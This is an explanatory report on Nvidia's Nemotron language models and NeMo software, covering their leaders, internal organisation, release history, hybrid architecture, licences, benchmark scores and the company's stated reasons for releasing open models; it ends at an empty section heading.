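# The leaders of Nvidia's Nemotron models and NeMo platform, and their case for open AI

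## Who leads Nemotron and NeMo

Nvidia designs the chips that train and run most of the world's large AI models, and it also builds its own models. Nemotron is its family of language models, which anyone may download along with the datasets and training recipes Nvidia releases. NeMo is its software for preparing data and for training, customising, evaluating and deploying models that generate text, speech or images. *Open Secret*, a post on Nvidia's blog, describes Nemotron as the general-purpose model and NeMo as the tools for turning it into a specialised one. Three vice presidents lead the work: Kari Briski (generative AI software), Jonathan Cohen (applied research) and Bryan Catanzaro (applied deep learning research).

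A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that determine the prediction, and training adjusts them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The weights alone don't show what data the model was trained on, so Catanzaro, in an interview for ByteByteGo's *How NVIDIA builds open models for the age of AI*, counts the data, tools and recipes as part of Nemotron too.

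Models are trained in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text and code. This gives it broad knowledge, but it does not yet follow instructions well. Post-training teaches it to do so. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from curated examples of good answers, and then move to reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to a correct result. Reasoning and safe behaviour also come largely from post-training.

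A large model does not fit on one chip, so its developers must divide the work. Nvidia's open-source software for this is Megatron, which TWIML AI's *Parallelism and Acceleration for Large Language Models with Bryan Catanzaro* (2021) describes as a framework for training giant language models. One of its methods, tensor parallelism, splits a single layer's arithmetic among several chips, so each holds only a slice of the weights. The name Nemotron combines Megatron and NeMo, short for "Neural Modules". Briski said in Stack Overflow's *Even the chip makers are making LLMs* (2026) that the two teams had come together and both deserved the credit. Catanzaro had started Megatron, and Cohen had led NeMo.

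### Three careers

Catanzaro became interested in running AI on Nvidia chips before the company had an AI business. In 2006 he was a graduate student at Berkeley, building machine-learning hardware, when Nvidia's chief scientist came to promote CUDA, new software for programming the company's graphics chips (GPUs) to do other kinds of calculation. In Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an interview that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert recorded in January 2026, Catanzaro recalls that he rewrote one piece of his program in about fifteen minutes and it ran some two hundred times faster than his code for an ordinary processor. When he interned at Nvidia in 2008, he found nobody else there doing much machine learning. His research at the company led to cuDNN, a library of fast routines for neural networks, according to his company biography, Nvidia's *Bryan Catanzaro*.

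He left in 2014 for the Silicon Valley laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu, where his colleagues included Andrew Ng and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. Two years later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, asked him to come back and build an applied research laboratory. He was its only member at first, but after three years it had 40 researchers, according to the profile *Working AI*. The laboratory helped invent DLSS, which uses AI to generate most of the pixels a video-game player sees.

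The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, appeared in 2017. Catanzaro says some other companies claimed at the time that nobody could build large ones on Nvidia hardware. He wanted Megatron to show that Nvidia's systems could do it if engineers partitioned the work well across many GPUs. He chose the name because he wanted to build the "biggest and baddest transformer". The first public release followed in 2019. He admits that ease of use was not among his aims, and users complained about this for years.

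Cohen has given fewer interviews about himself, and the public record of his career is patchier. An old Nvidia author page, *Jonathan Cohen*, still lists him as a senior director leading the company's speech and language tools, including NeMo. According to the page, he had earlier spent eight years at Nvidia in engineering and research, then three at Apple as a director of engineering. The Org's *Jonathan Cohen*, a third-party profile, adds a degree in mathematics and computer science from Brown University, work in visual effects, and a role in founding Nvidia's deep learning software organisation. It also dates his vice presidency to September 2018, which is doubtful because it lists the senior directorship among his earlier posts. September 2018 may instead be when he returned from Apple. After NeMo, he led the Llama Nemotron models, a 2025 series that Nvidia made by further training Meta's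 open-weight Llama models to reason.

Briski comes from product management. Her mother taught programming at night school, and she grew up with a modem and the family television as a screen. After earning a computer engineering degree at the University of Pittsburgh, she went straight to IBM, where she wrote software for chip design. She joined Nvidia in 2016. According to her Nvidia blog page, *Kari Briski*, she now "oversees strategy, roadmaps and requirements for AI software and services".

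Her background shows in how she talks about the models. She told Stack Overflow that Nvidia treats a Nemotron model like any software library: users report bugs and ask for features, and the team trains in the fixes and releases a new version on a published roadmap. When the interviewer asked whether outsiders could submit changes to a model directly, as they can with open-source code, she said, "Not yet, but they will."

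One trade report from March 2026 listed Briski as a senior vice president, but she introduced herself that month as vice president of generative AI software for enterprise. Nvidia's own page gives the same title, as did Martindale (2026) in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* on 3 December. Catanzaro's title has not changed since at least 2019.

Cohen's current position is less certain. Nvidia described him as vice president of applied research in September 2025. SDD Wiki's *Jonathan Cohen*, a page of notes on a 2026 event, lists a man of that name as "biology computing leader at NVIDIA". This could well be the same person, because The Org credits Cohen with BioNeMo, Nvidia's software for biology and drug discovery. But Nvidia does not appear to have announced a move, and a speaker listing is weak evidence of one.

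### How separate efforts became one project

For several years Nvidia had no single Nemotron project. Catanzaro describes the company as decentralised and full of "volunteers", meaning that skilled staff can always leave for another job and so largely choose what they work on. One group would have a model and another a dataset, and the groups barely acknowledged each other in their papers. He told Interconnects that with *k* independent efforts, the company needed *k* times the GPUs. He thinks this slowed Nemotron down, and he dates the change of mind to roughly the year and a half before January 2026.

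To fix this, he at first wanted a rule that nobody at Nvidia could publish an AI paper unless the work was clearly part of Nemotron. He never imposed it because he concluded it would only breed resentment. He says "invitation and not control" worked instead. He, Cohen and Briski had each come to language models independently and had not always worked closely. They agreed that Nemotron would be one project, and each repeatedly told their own teams so, without giving detailed orders.

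Besides agreeing among themselves, Nemotron's leaders had to make the work more transparent. Catanzaro says it had been opaque, and researchers dislike showing colleagues unfinished work. So the leaders divided Nemotron into about twenty areas and gave each one a "pilot in command". The term comes from aviation, where several pilots may be on board but only one lands the aircraft. The pilot in command gathers proposals, works out with the group which experiments would prove or disprove them, and writes up the decision for others to review. Meetings are open to people elsewhere in the company. An internal website lists every proposal under its own identifier, so researchers on other teams can see what an area needs and offer to help.

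In a September 2025 Nvidia podcast, Catanzaro said that some of the areas correspond to stages of development, such as pre-training and post-training, and others to abilities, such as understanding images or recalling details from a very long text. Each area has several teams, some theoretical and some close to pure engineering.

Cohen explained in the same conversation why this division has limits. Large software projects are usually split into modules, with each team building its own part and agreeing with the others on a clean interface. Conway's law, an old observation about programming, is that the software's structure then comes to mirror the organisation's. A model can't be divided this way, because the people working on images and the people working on long texts must eventually put everything into one training recipe and one mixture of data, and a change that suits one group can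 hurt the other. Cohen called it "a real struggle" to scale such an effort to a very large team, and said that one of the most important principles Nvidia had settled on was internal openness.

Part of the answer is what Catanzaro calls an integration study. Graduate students in machine learning learn to run ablations, in which they train a model with and without one change, hold everything else fixed, and measure the difference. This isolates the value of a single idea, which is also what an author needs for a paper. An integration study combines a hundred ideas and tests whether the result beats the previous version. Changes that each help on their own may clash when combined, and only a run that includes them all will reveal it. But a combined run doesn't measure the value of any one idea, so integration studies cannot replace ablations. Lambert, whose own institute also builds open models,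 said in the interview that ablations remain necessary, but that an idea then has to pass a further test before it goes into the model.

This flattering account of the leaders' management is their own, though they also report difficulties. About four teams share the engineering of Megatron, and Catanzaro says coordinating that work has "not been easy". At times, he says, people wanted to split off their own version, and the leaders had to bring the code back together.

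### People and computing time

In January 2026, Catanzaro said about 500 people were working "pretty much full-time" on Nemotron technologies. He said about 2,000 were invited to that week's all-hands meeting, including people around the company who want to extend the models or help customers adopt them. He put the true size of the project somewhere between the two. The team behind Parakeet, Nvidia's speech-recognition models, considered itself part of the core effort by then, but would not have a year earlier. A good fraction of the 500 work on systems problems, such as how to train with less precise arithmetic, which requires less computation, rather than on what most people would think of as the model.

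Computing time is harder to get than people. Cohen says Nvidia was able to build the Llama Nemotron models in one to two months because other teams gave up computing time for them. Catanzaro told Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs*, that his team's main complaint was the limit on its GPUs and that much of his job had become finding more. He said Huang responds to such requests by apologizing that the chips "are sold". A group that gives up computing time therefore has less for its own work, and a project that depends on other groups' time needs the rest of the company to believe in it. Catanzaro said in April 2026 that Nemotron had received that kind of attention only in the previous six months.

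### Who approves a release

Conference and press biographies tend to credit a single leader. HumanX's *Bryan Catanzaro*, for example, describes him as "leading the Nemotron team". Catanzaro's own account, in which three vice presidents had to agree, is more credible because he had no reason to play down his role. A pilot in command settles technical questions within one area, but there is no public information on who decides whether to release a finished model, on what date and with which of its datasets.

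Briski is responsible for roadmaps and requirements, and she has mentioned a formal "Plan of Record Process" that changes to a model's design must go through. She did not say whether it also covers what the team publishes. Catanzaro said that Nvidia used to be "a little gun-shy" about some investments in openness, and that a change of view within the company during 2025 had made them possible. He was answering a question about the legal risk of releasing pre-training data, so approval for releasing the data probably came from someone above Briski, Cohen and Catanzaro. Catanzaro's boss, at least in January 2026, was Jonah Alben, a long-serving Nvidia executive. Huang is above them all, and Nvidia announced that the board reinstated him as chief executive in November 2026. Nvidia has not explained whether Alben or Huang personally approves Nemotron releases, or what happens when Briski, Cohen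 and Catanzaro disagree about one.

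## What Nvidia has released, and under which licences

Nvidia announced seven Nemotron releases in the eight months to August 2026. Within two years it had also changed the models' architecture, base model and licence. As a result, many descriptions of Nemotron are out of date. Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), an overview of the family, includes a long table of common errors.

Nvidia uses the numbers 3 and 4 for two unrelated generations each. Nemotron-3 8B dates from 2023 and Nemotron 3 from December 2025. Nemotron-4 340B dates from 2024, and the first Nemotron 4 model is due in 2027. Nvidia now counts its Llama-based models as Nemotron 1, so its two earliest models are outside the sequence.

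### The releases in order

Nvidia released Nemotron-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in November 2023. Developers had to request access, and under Nvidia's 2023 licence they could not use the model or its output to improve any language model outside Nvidia's own set.

In June 2024 Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B in three versions: a base model, one that follows instructions, and a reward model, which scores the quality of answers. Developers could use them to make synthetic data. The instruction-following version writes many answers, the reward model ranks them, and the developer trains a different model on the best. The 2023 licence would have prohibited this. Nvidia wrote a new licence for the 340B model, the NVIDIA Open Model License, in which it gave up any claim to the outputs.

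For the next year or so, Nvidia's main Nemotron models were improved versions of Meta's Llama models. The series began in September 2024 and grew to include a 49-billion-parameter Super and a 253-billion-parameter Ultra. Nvidia's *Build More Accurate and Efficient AI Agents*, a 2025 post about the Super model, described the family as building on "the strongest open models in the ecosystem".

Nvidia's researchers were already working on a replacement. Nemotron-H, a research model released on 19 March 2025, was Nvidia's first to combine the transformer with a newer design called Mamba. Nemotron Nano 2, released on 18 August 2025, turned that hybrid into a product. Nvidia trained it from scratch, but some specialised models still start from other companies' models. Nvidia's current content-safety model, for example, is a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma.

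Nemotron 3 made the hybrid a mixture-of-experts model. Nvidia released Nano first, on 15 December 2025. Invezz's *Nvidia unveils Nemotron 3* (2025) reported then that Super and Ultra would follow in early 2026. Super came out on 11 March 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models. In April, Nvidia released Nano Omni, which also accepts images, audio and video. It did not release Ultra until 4 June, the date of Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026). Super has about 120 billion parameters and Ultra about 550 billion.

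Nemotron 3.5 is a set of upgrades to that generation. Lightning, released on 11 August 2026, has the same number of parameters as Nano but performs better. Two more models followed on 15 October (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems*). Super VL has 120 billion parameters and can interpret images. Bolt is based on Super VL and has 74 billion parameters. Nvidia stores Bolt's weights at 2 bits each so that the model fits in 24 gigabytes of memory, as much as a high-end PC graphics card has. Decision, an 8-billion-parameter model for quick choices such as where to send a customer's request, is due in mid-December.

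Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 on 1 December 2026. The first model, Super, is due in early 2027, with Ultra and Lightning to follow. Nvidia promises a new architecture and token generation up to five times faster, but outsiders cannot test either claim until it releases a model.

Nemotron 4 is also the main project of the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia launched on 16 March 2026. The eight founding members were Mistral AI, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI, Sarvam, Black Forest Labs, Perplexity, Cursor and LangChain. Nvidia and Mistral agreed to develop a base model together, train it on Nvidia's cloud and build Nemotron 4 on top of it. The other commitments are looser, since Nvidia announced only that members "may contribute" expertise. IT之家's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December announcement, also names Databricks and CrowdStrike as partners, and ReversingLabs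 and Veracode as new cybersecurity members.

### How the hybrid design works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the list of numbers that represents the token. In an ordinary transformer, attention layers let a token draw on earlier tokens by comparing it with all of them, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. At a million tokens, the limit for most Nemotron 3 models, a single attention layer would have to compare about 500 billion pairs.

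Mamba-2 layers avoid this by keeping a fixed-size summary of the text and updating it as each token arrives, so twice the text takes only twice the work. But a fixed-size summary must lose some information, and models made only of these layers are poor at retrieving one specific fact from a long document. So Nvidia uses Mamba-2 for most of the sequence processing and places a few attention layers at selected depths.

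The mixture-of-experts layers reduce computation in a different part of the model. A standard transformer also passes every token through the same large block of parameters. Nvidia replaces this block with many smaller networks, called experts. A small trained component, the router, picks a few experts for each token, and the layer combines their results. The model can therefore have many more parameters than it uses for any one token.

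Super and Ultra add a refinement called LatentMoE, which compresses each token's list of numbers before sending it to the experts and expands the result afterwards. Each expert then needs less computation, and according to Nvidia this lets the model use four times as many experts with the same total amount of computation.

Both models also learn to predict several tokens ahead. When they generate text, the extra predictions serve as a quick draft that the full model can check in one pass, which is faster than producing each token separately. Lightning learns the same way, but in its model card for Lightning (2026), Nvidia advises against using the built-in predictions as drafts and supplies separate draft models.

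Nemotron 3 Nano has 31.6 billion parameters, but its design uses only about a tenth of them for each token. Nvidia says 3 billion are active, while Artificial Analysis (2026) counts 3.6 billion for Lightning, which is the same size. Each active parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs around 6 or 7 billion operations, compared with 63 billion if every parameter were used.

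All 31.6 billion parameters have to be in memory, because the router may choose any expert for the next token. At 16 bits each, they take up about 63 gigabytes. They fit on one of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, but the remaining space limits Lightning to about 256,000 tokens of text on that chip instead of a million. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up about 16 gigabytes, not counting the scaling factors that such formats store with each block of parameters.

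Nvidia does most of the pre-training of Super and Ultra in NVFP4, its own 4-bit format, so the weights adapt to the lower precision from the start. Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits after training can make it less accurate.

### Which data and recipes are public

Nvidia says it has published more than 10 trillion tokens of pre-training data, about 50 million post-training samples and 55 environments for reinforcement learning. It releases the training code and recipes under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. In November 2026 Nvidia added a chemistry dataset for scientific agents.

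Anyone can reuse most of the post-training data. Around 50 of the datasets carry a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0) that allows copying, changes and commercial use as long as the user gives credit. They cover many subjects, including mathematics, coding, tool use and safety.

The pre-training data comes with much stricter terms. Developers must apply for access to the main web, mathematics and code collections and accept a separate data agreement. They may use the data only to train their own models and may not pass it on. Nvidia can end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, after which developers have 14 days to delete every copy. Nvidia also grants no rights to copyrighted material in the collections. A university group could train a model on this data, but it could not publish a cleaned-up version for others to check.

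On its Hugging Face page, Nvidia nevertheless describes the Nemotron datasets, including the web-scale pre-training collections, as "released under permissive licenses". Nvidia also argues on its open-source page that a model nobody can reproduce is "just a licensed black box". By that standard, Nemotron's post-training is fairly open, but outsiders can repeat the pre-training only with permission that Nvidia may withdraw.

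It is hard to tell how much pre-training data Nvidia holds back. Lightning trained on more than 20 trillion tokens and Super VL on about 26 trillion, roughly twice the published amount or more. But developers often train on good text several times, so the difference does not show how much data is unpublished. In August 2026, the model cards for Super, Ultra and Lightning also linked to two dataset addresses that did not work.

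The cards do describe how Nvidia made and filtered the data. Other companies' models, such as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, generated many of the worked solutions used to train Lightning. Nvidia found that some of these models occasionally produced nationalistic narratives, and it removed the examples that its keyword filters caught.

### How the models score

Artificial Analysis combines several tests of reasoning, coding and office work into a single Intelligence Index. Ultra scored 47.7 in June 2026, more than any other American open-weight model. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K2.6, scored 53.9. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published in April, lists scores of 60 for GPT-5.5, the best closed model, and 57 for Claude Opus 4.7, which is also closed. Kimi K2.6 scored practically the same in April and June, so the figures should be comparable.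 Artificial Analysis ran the tests on Ultra itself, but did so before the model's release and in partnership with Nvidia.

Nvidia does worse in the November 2026 figures, which come from Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models on version 5.0.1 of the index.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 |
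| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion | 16 billion | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z AI | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | 501 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 120 billion | 12 billion | 14 |

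Thinking Machines, Mistral and Reflection, three founding members of Nvidia's coalition, have open-weight models that score higher than Super VL. Most models in the table are far larger, which accounts for some of the gap. But Qwen3.8 27B also scores higher, with less than a quarter of Super VL's parameters, although it uses all of them for every token. Super VL's advantage is speed. It generated about 300 tokens a second in the same comparison, against 47 for the Qwen model and 31 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

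These scores can't be compared with the earlier ones, because Artificial Analysis keeps making its index harder. Lightning scored 24 in August but only 6 in the firm's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightningの知能、性能、料金の分析*, which uses version 5.0.1 of the index. The November comparison also leaves out Ultra, but Ultra would probably not come close to Kimi, because Nvidia considers Super VL comparable to its largest reasoning models.

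Nvidia's own tests show a similar trade-off. According to the model card, Lightning solved 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen 3.6 35B solved 70%. Lightning did better at following instructions precisely. Nvidia says it aims for the most accuracy for a given amount of computation, and these results are consistent with that.

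### What the licences allow

Nvidia's overview lists at least six licence labels across the Nemotron models, and a few minor ones rule out commercial use. Five licences cover the main releases.

| Licence | Nemotron models | Required when passing the model on | Lawsuits that end a user's rights | Guardrail clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Open Model License (2024, revised 2025) | Nemotron-4 340B, Llama-based models | Copy of licence, Nvidia notice | Copyright or patent suits over the model, including counterclaims | Absent in 2024, strict by April 2025, softer from October 2025 |
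| Llama 3.1 Community License | Models based on Llama 3.1, in addition to Nvidia's terms | Copy of licence, "Built with Llama" label | Intellectual-property suits over the model or its outputs | Separate acceptable-use policy |
| NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License (December 2025) | Nemotron 3 Nano and Super | Copy of licence, existing notices | Copyright or patent suits over the model or its outputs, including counterclaims | None |
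| NVIDIA Open Model Agreement (April 2026) | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Copy of licence, existing notices | Same as the row above | None |
| OpenMDW-1.1 (May 2026) | Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nemotron 3.5 | Copy of licence, existing notices | Copyright or patent suits over the model, unless the other side sued first | None |

All five licences allow commercial use and let people modify a model and distribute the result. Meta's has the most conditions. According to Nvidia's 2024 licence notice for one of the Llama-based models, Meta's terms apply as well as Nvidia's. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out need separate permission from Meta. Anyone who distributes a model derived from Llama must also begin its name with "Llama", which is why Nvidia's models of that period do.

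The 28 April 2025 version of an earlier Nvidia licence automatically ended the rights of anyone who bypassed, disabled or reduced the effectiveness of a "safety guardrail" in the model, whatever the reason. Read literally, this covered a company whose fine-tuning accidentally made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. The original text of June 2024 had no such rule.

Nvidia's revision of 24 October 2025 softened the rule by letting users remove a guardrail if they replaced it with a "substantially similar" one suited to their purpose. Nvidia left the rule out of its Nemotron licence of 15 December 2025, along with the obligation to follow its ethics terms and its right to change the licence later. The rights that licence grants are irrevocable unless the user sues. Neither Nvidia's Open Model Agreement of April 2026 nor OpenMDW-1.1 restored the guardrail rule.

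It is less clear when the change reached users. The December licence is dated the day Nano was released, but Invezz reported that day that Nano came under the older licence. Super seems to have switched after its release. In the Reddit post *Nvidia updated the Nemotron Super 3 122B A12B license*, the user JockY cited change logs for three versions of the model as evidence and welcomed the end of the "rug-pull clauses". Nvidia's Community Model License, a separate and more restrictive document, still forbids bypassing guardrails.

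Nvidia does not appear to have explained why it dropped the clause for Nemotron. It did explain its later move to OpenMDW, a licence that the non-profit Linux Foundation wrote for AI models. In the Linux Foundation's (2026) announcement on 28 May, Briski said the aim was "a simpler, more consistent standard for open models at scale". Briski's explanation is plausible given the earlier mixture of Nvidia licences, but it doesn't cover guardrails.

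OpenMDW-1.1 is a short licence that lets users do anything with the model and the materials supplied with it, provided they keep the licence and existing notices when they pass them on. It places no conditions on outputs. Unlike Nvidia's own licences, it does not require users to cover the company's costs if a third party sues over their use of the model.

The licence's rule on lawsuits is disputed. Under version 1.0, users lost their rights only if they filed a patent suit. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), the Linux Foundation's application to have the licence recognised as open source, explains that corporate legal teams asked for copyright suits to count too. An author who uses Nemotron and then sues because Nvidia trained it on their books would therefore lose the right to use it. One reviewer in the *For Approval* discussion thread asked why the author should also lose all the accompanying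 material, when the copyright claim would realistically concern only the model's parameters. Another reply in the same thread pointed out that most custom model licences are harsher, and that developers who want to keep the right to sue can choose a model under Apache 2.0 or MIT, both standard open-source licences.

The foundation applied on 13 August 2026 to the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, and no decision appears to be public. Nvidia already calls Nemotron "truly open source" on its product page, but in its overview it rejects that description and recommends "open model" or "open weights".

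Users may also have trouble telling which licence applies to the model they have. Nvidia's open-source page lists all of Nemotron 3 under OpenMDW-1.1, but according to the more detailed overview, Nano and Super never moved to it. As of August 2026, the download pages for Nano, Super and Ultra only linked to a licence text on another website, which could be changed without the change appearing in the model's own change log. The download pages for Lightning include the full licence.

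## Why the leaders say Nvidia gives its models away

Nemotron models are free to download. Constellation Research's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 3 open models to enable multi-agent systems* (2025) says Nvidia doesn't need to charge for models because it makes its money on GPUs. Catanzaro told Interconnects that Nemotron is "actually a business decision" rather than charity. He says it helps Nvidia find out what its future chips must do and helps the AI market grow. Cohen and Briski add arguments about how research reaches its users and who controls AI, and Nvidia has more recently appealed to American leadership in technology.

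### Learning what future chips must do

Catanzaro says Nvidia picks a few kinds of calculation for its chips to accelerate and leaves the other 99% or so to somebody else. For AI, the right choice depends on how developers build their models: how precisely they store each number, how they arrange the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and how many weights they can set to zero so that the chip can skip them.

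Nvidia can't learn all this by asking its customers. Catanzaro says that Meta, for example, helps as much as it can. But AI companies guard the answers closely because they come from very expensive experiments. Nvidia therefore runs its own experiments, which Catanzaro considers necessary for it "to continue to exist as a company".

Briski told Stack Overflow that the engineers who train models talk to the chip architects every day. While the architects are planning the next generation, the model engineers can point to a recurring problem and suggest a change. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2025) for *Why Nvidia Is Building Its Own LLMs*, she said the lessons from training models cover storage and networking as well as the GPU. She compared Nemotron to the self-driving car that Nvidia tests around the Bay Area: "It's not to compete," she said. "It's really just to understand."

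The best-documented link between the models and the chips is 4-bit training. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so Nvidia groups the numbers into blocks and gives each block scaling factors. Its Blackwell GPUs have circuits that do this arithmetic quickly. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that Nvidia pre-trained Ultra in 4-bit precision on 20 trillion tokens. Briski says that a model compressed only after training usually loses one or two per cent of its accuracy.

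But according to ByteByteGo, Catanzaro's team tried 4-bit pre-training because it knew Blackwell would have fast 4-bit hardware. Here the chip shaped the model, at least at first. That is good evidence that the two teams work closely together, but weaker evidence for Catanzaro's first job, in which training models is supposed to shape the chips. The "context memory engine", new hardware for storing the very long inputs that AI agents use, may be a better example. Briski mentioned it when describing the feedback to the architects, though she didn't say which experiments led to it.

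Catanzaro gives two reasons for Nvidia to release its models, even if it must train them anyway to design chips. The first is that a team can easily fool itself about a private model, and releasing it to real users guards against this. The second, which he gave in Nvidia's 2025 podcast, is that fast 4-bit hardware is of little use "if no one understands how to use it". Nemotron shows customers that the method works and how to copy it. Catanzaro thinks developers still don't make enough use of an earlier hardware feature, which has let Nvidia's GPUs speed up networks with many zero weights since the Ampere generation in 2020.

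His second answer is more convincing, because a hardware feature that nobody uses won't sell chips. But it only justifies publishing a recipe, and perhaps a model to prove that the recipe works. It doesn't justify publishing trillions of tokens of training data, which Nvidia also does.

### Growing the market and delivering research

One reason is the second purpose Catanzaro gives for Nemotron. Nvidia sells to cloud companies, startups, old industrial firms and governments, so it has a chance to sell more chips wherever AI grows. According to Kantrowitz, a company that gets an open model working to its liking may then run bigger workloads at a cloud provider such as AWS or Oracle, which raises demand for Nvidia's hardware. When Nvidia released Lightning in August 2026, Huang similarly said that free AI means more demand for chips, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils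 New Open-Source AI Model* (2026).

Catanzaro's precedent is CUDA, which Nvidia promoted to universities from the start. Two researchers who took it up, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, used GPUs to train AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that began the deep learning boom. Catanzaro says nobody could have planned that from the top down. He wants to help "the Alex Krizhevsky of the future", a graduate student who would struggle to invent the next such technology without open models and data. He also expects openness to speed up the whole field, since organisations that share nothing must each rediscover the same things. Cohen added that Nvidia's own researchers often test ideas on other organisations' open-weight models.

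Cohen argues that giving models away lets Nvidia deliver improvements that don't come in a chip. Customers have to buy a faster chip to benefit from it, but they can run a better-trained model on the hardware they already have. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step uses tokens. If a better-trained model needs 2,000 tokens for an answer of the same quality where the old one needed 10,000, Cohen says, "that's a 5x speedup".

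Catanzaro gave a similar example for training. He said Nvidia had made pre-training four times as fast by improving its pre-training dataset. This is the company's own figure, and it compares versions of Nvidia's data with each other, not with another laboratory's data. Cohen asked how Nvidia could package improvements like these for the rest of the world, and said "the only answer" is to teach everyone by publishing the models, data and algorithms.

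Publishing is only one answer. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to efficient reasoning over the internet, and a company can also sell a dataset. Publishing is the natural choice for a company that wants other developers to train and run their own models and buy chips to do so. Cohen's argument therefore depends on Catanzaro's second job.

At the same speed per token, an answer with a fifth of the tokens needs about a fifth of the chip time, so Nvidia sells more chips only if customers ask for more than five times as many answers. In January 2025, an efficient open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek shook the stock market by raising doubts about how much hardware AI needs, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open source AI gap*. Catanzaro's trouble getting GPUs for his own team in 2026 suggests that demand has kept up so far, but it doesn't show how much open models contributed.

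### Does openness favour Nvidia's chips?

Briski gave a commercial reason at a press briefing in December 2025, saying that if Nvidia is the best development platform, people will "choose our platform, choose our GPU". Gizmodo's *Nvidia Wants To Be Your Open Source Model Provider* took this to mean that Nvidia wants new models to suit its own chips rather than those of China's growing industry. In friendlier terms, Lambert told Catanzaro that Nvidia gains a great advantage over AMD if AI research happens mostly on its GPUs. Catanzaro replied that Nvidia welcomes competition and isn't thinking about how to prevent it, but is "very self-interested in staying engaged with the community".

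Cohen compared the models to Nvidia's data-centre hardware. The company designs a complete system, then breaks it up and lets customers take the parts they want. He listed the processor, storage and networking as parts they could replace with someone else's, but did not list the GPU. In the same way, he said, companies that train language models for a living are free to take Nvidia's software, data or recipes and change them.

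How much rivals gain depends on what they use. Datasets and good ideas about architecture are equally useful on any chip. ByteByteGo notes that after Nvidia published its hybrid results in 2024, the Chinese teams behind Qwen and Kimi also moved toward hybrid designs. The 4-bit format, however, runs at full speed only on chips with circuits for it. Catanzaro also said that with Megatron, Nvidia wants to put its products "forward in the best light". So Nvidia gives much of its research to everyone, but has done the most work to make it run well on its own hardware.

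Nvidia also has a defensive reason that its leaders mention less often. A popular open model can draw developers to the chips it runs best on, and Nvidia wants those chips to be its own. The Decoder refers to reports that DeepSeek trained a new model entirely on Huawei chips, and suggests that more developers, particularly in China, could switch to Huawei's hardware if the reports are true. Other reports said DeepSeek was still training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

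### Customisation and control

Briski argues mainly from the customer's side. A company that rents a closed model depends on an outside service whose decisions it can't control or audit. Some of Nvidia's customers also told her they couldn't trust certain models because they didn't know what the developers had trained them on. When Nvidia released its datasets, she says, "we got a lot more engagement". Customers could inspect the data, use parts of it and generate more for their own field. She also expects most AI systems to combine several specialised models, which is easier if a company can modify each of them.

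Cohen said, for example, that a company whose policies rule out some of Nvidia's data can train its own version without it, and that a national project can add more text in its own language. Catanzaro is more concerned with confidential information, since a company's most valuable data is usually its most sensitive. A company can run Nemotron on a machine with no internet connection, under its existing security rules. He compares intelligence to potential energy, which does nothing until somebody applies it, and he thinks each organisation knows best how to apply intelligence to its own problems.

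By December 2026 Briski was calling this a matter of ownership. *英伟达：开源 AI 正掀起一场软件界的工业革命*, a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), says she told an audience in Washington that companies must reconsider who owns the intelligence behind their software. To show how cheap customisation can be, she cited CodeRabbit, a maker of code-review software, which spent $100 fine-tuning a Nemotron model. That figure probably leaves out staff time and data preparation.

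She makes the same case to governments. In *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026), she wrote in October that organisations could customise the models with local data and run them on infrastructure they control, which Nvidia would like to sell them. A government that stops renting a foreign AI service and buys Nvidia's chips still depends on an American supplier and American export rules. Martindale notes that Nvidia's slogan "own your own intelligence" came shortly after the United States tightened its export controls. Open weights reduce the dependence somewhat, because a government can move them to other hardware.

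The argument from transparency depends on how much Nvidia discloses, and both Briski and Cohen have overstated this. Briski told Stack Overflow that the models are "fully open source", including the training data, and Cohen said in 2025 that "everything you need to reproduce what we did is there". But there are limits on Nvidia's pre-training data, and Nvidia itself rejects the term "open source" in its overview. Neither Briski nor Cohen appears to have answered this criticism directly. Catanzaro comes closest when he says that openness takes courage, which helps to explain why a company might hold data back.

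### American leadership and Chinese models

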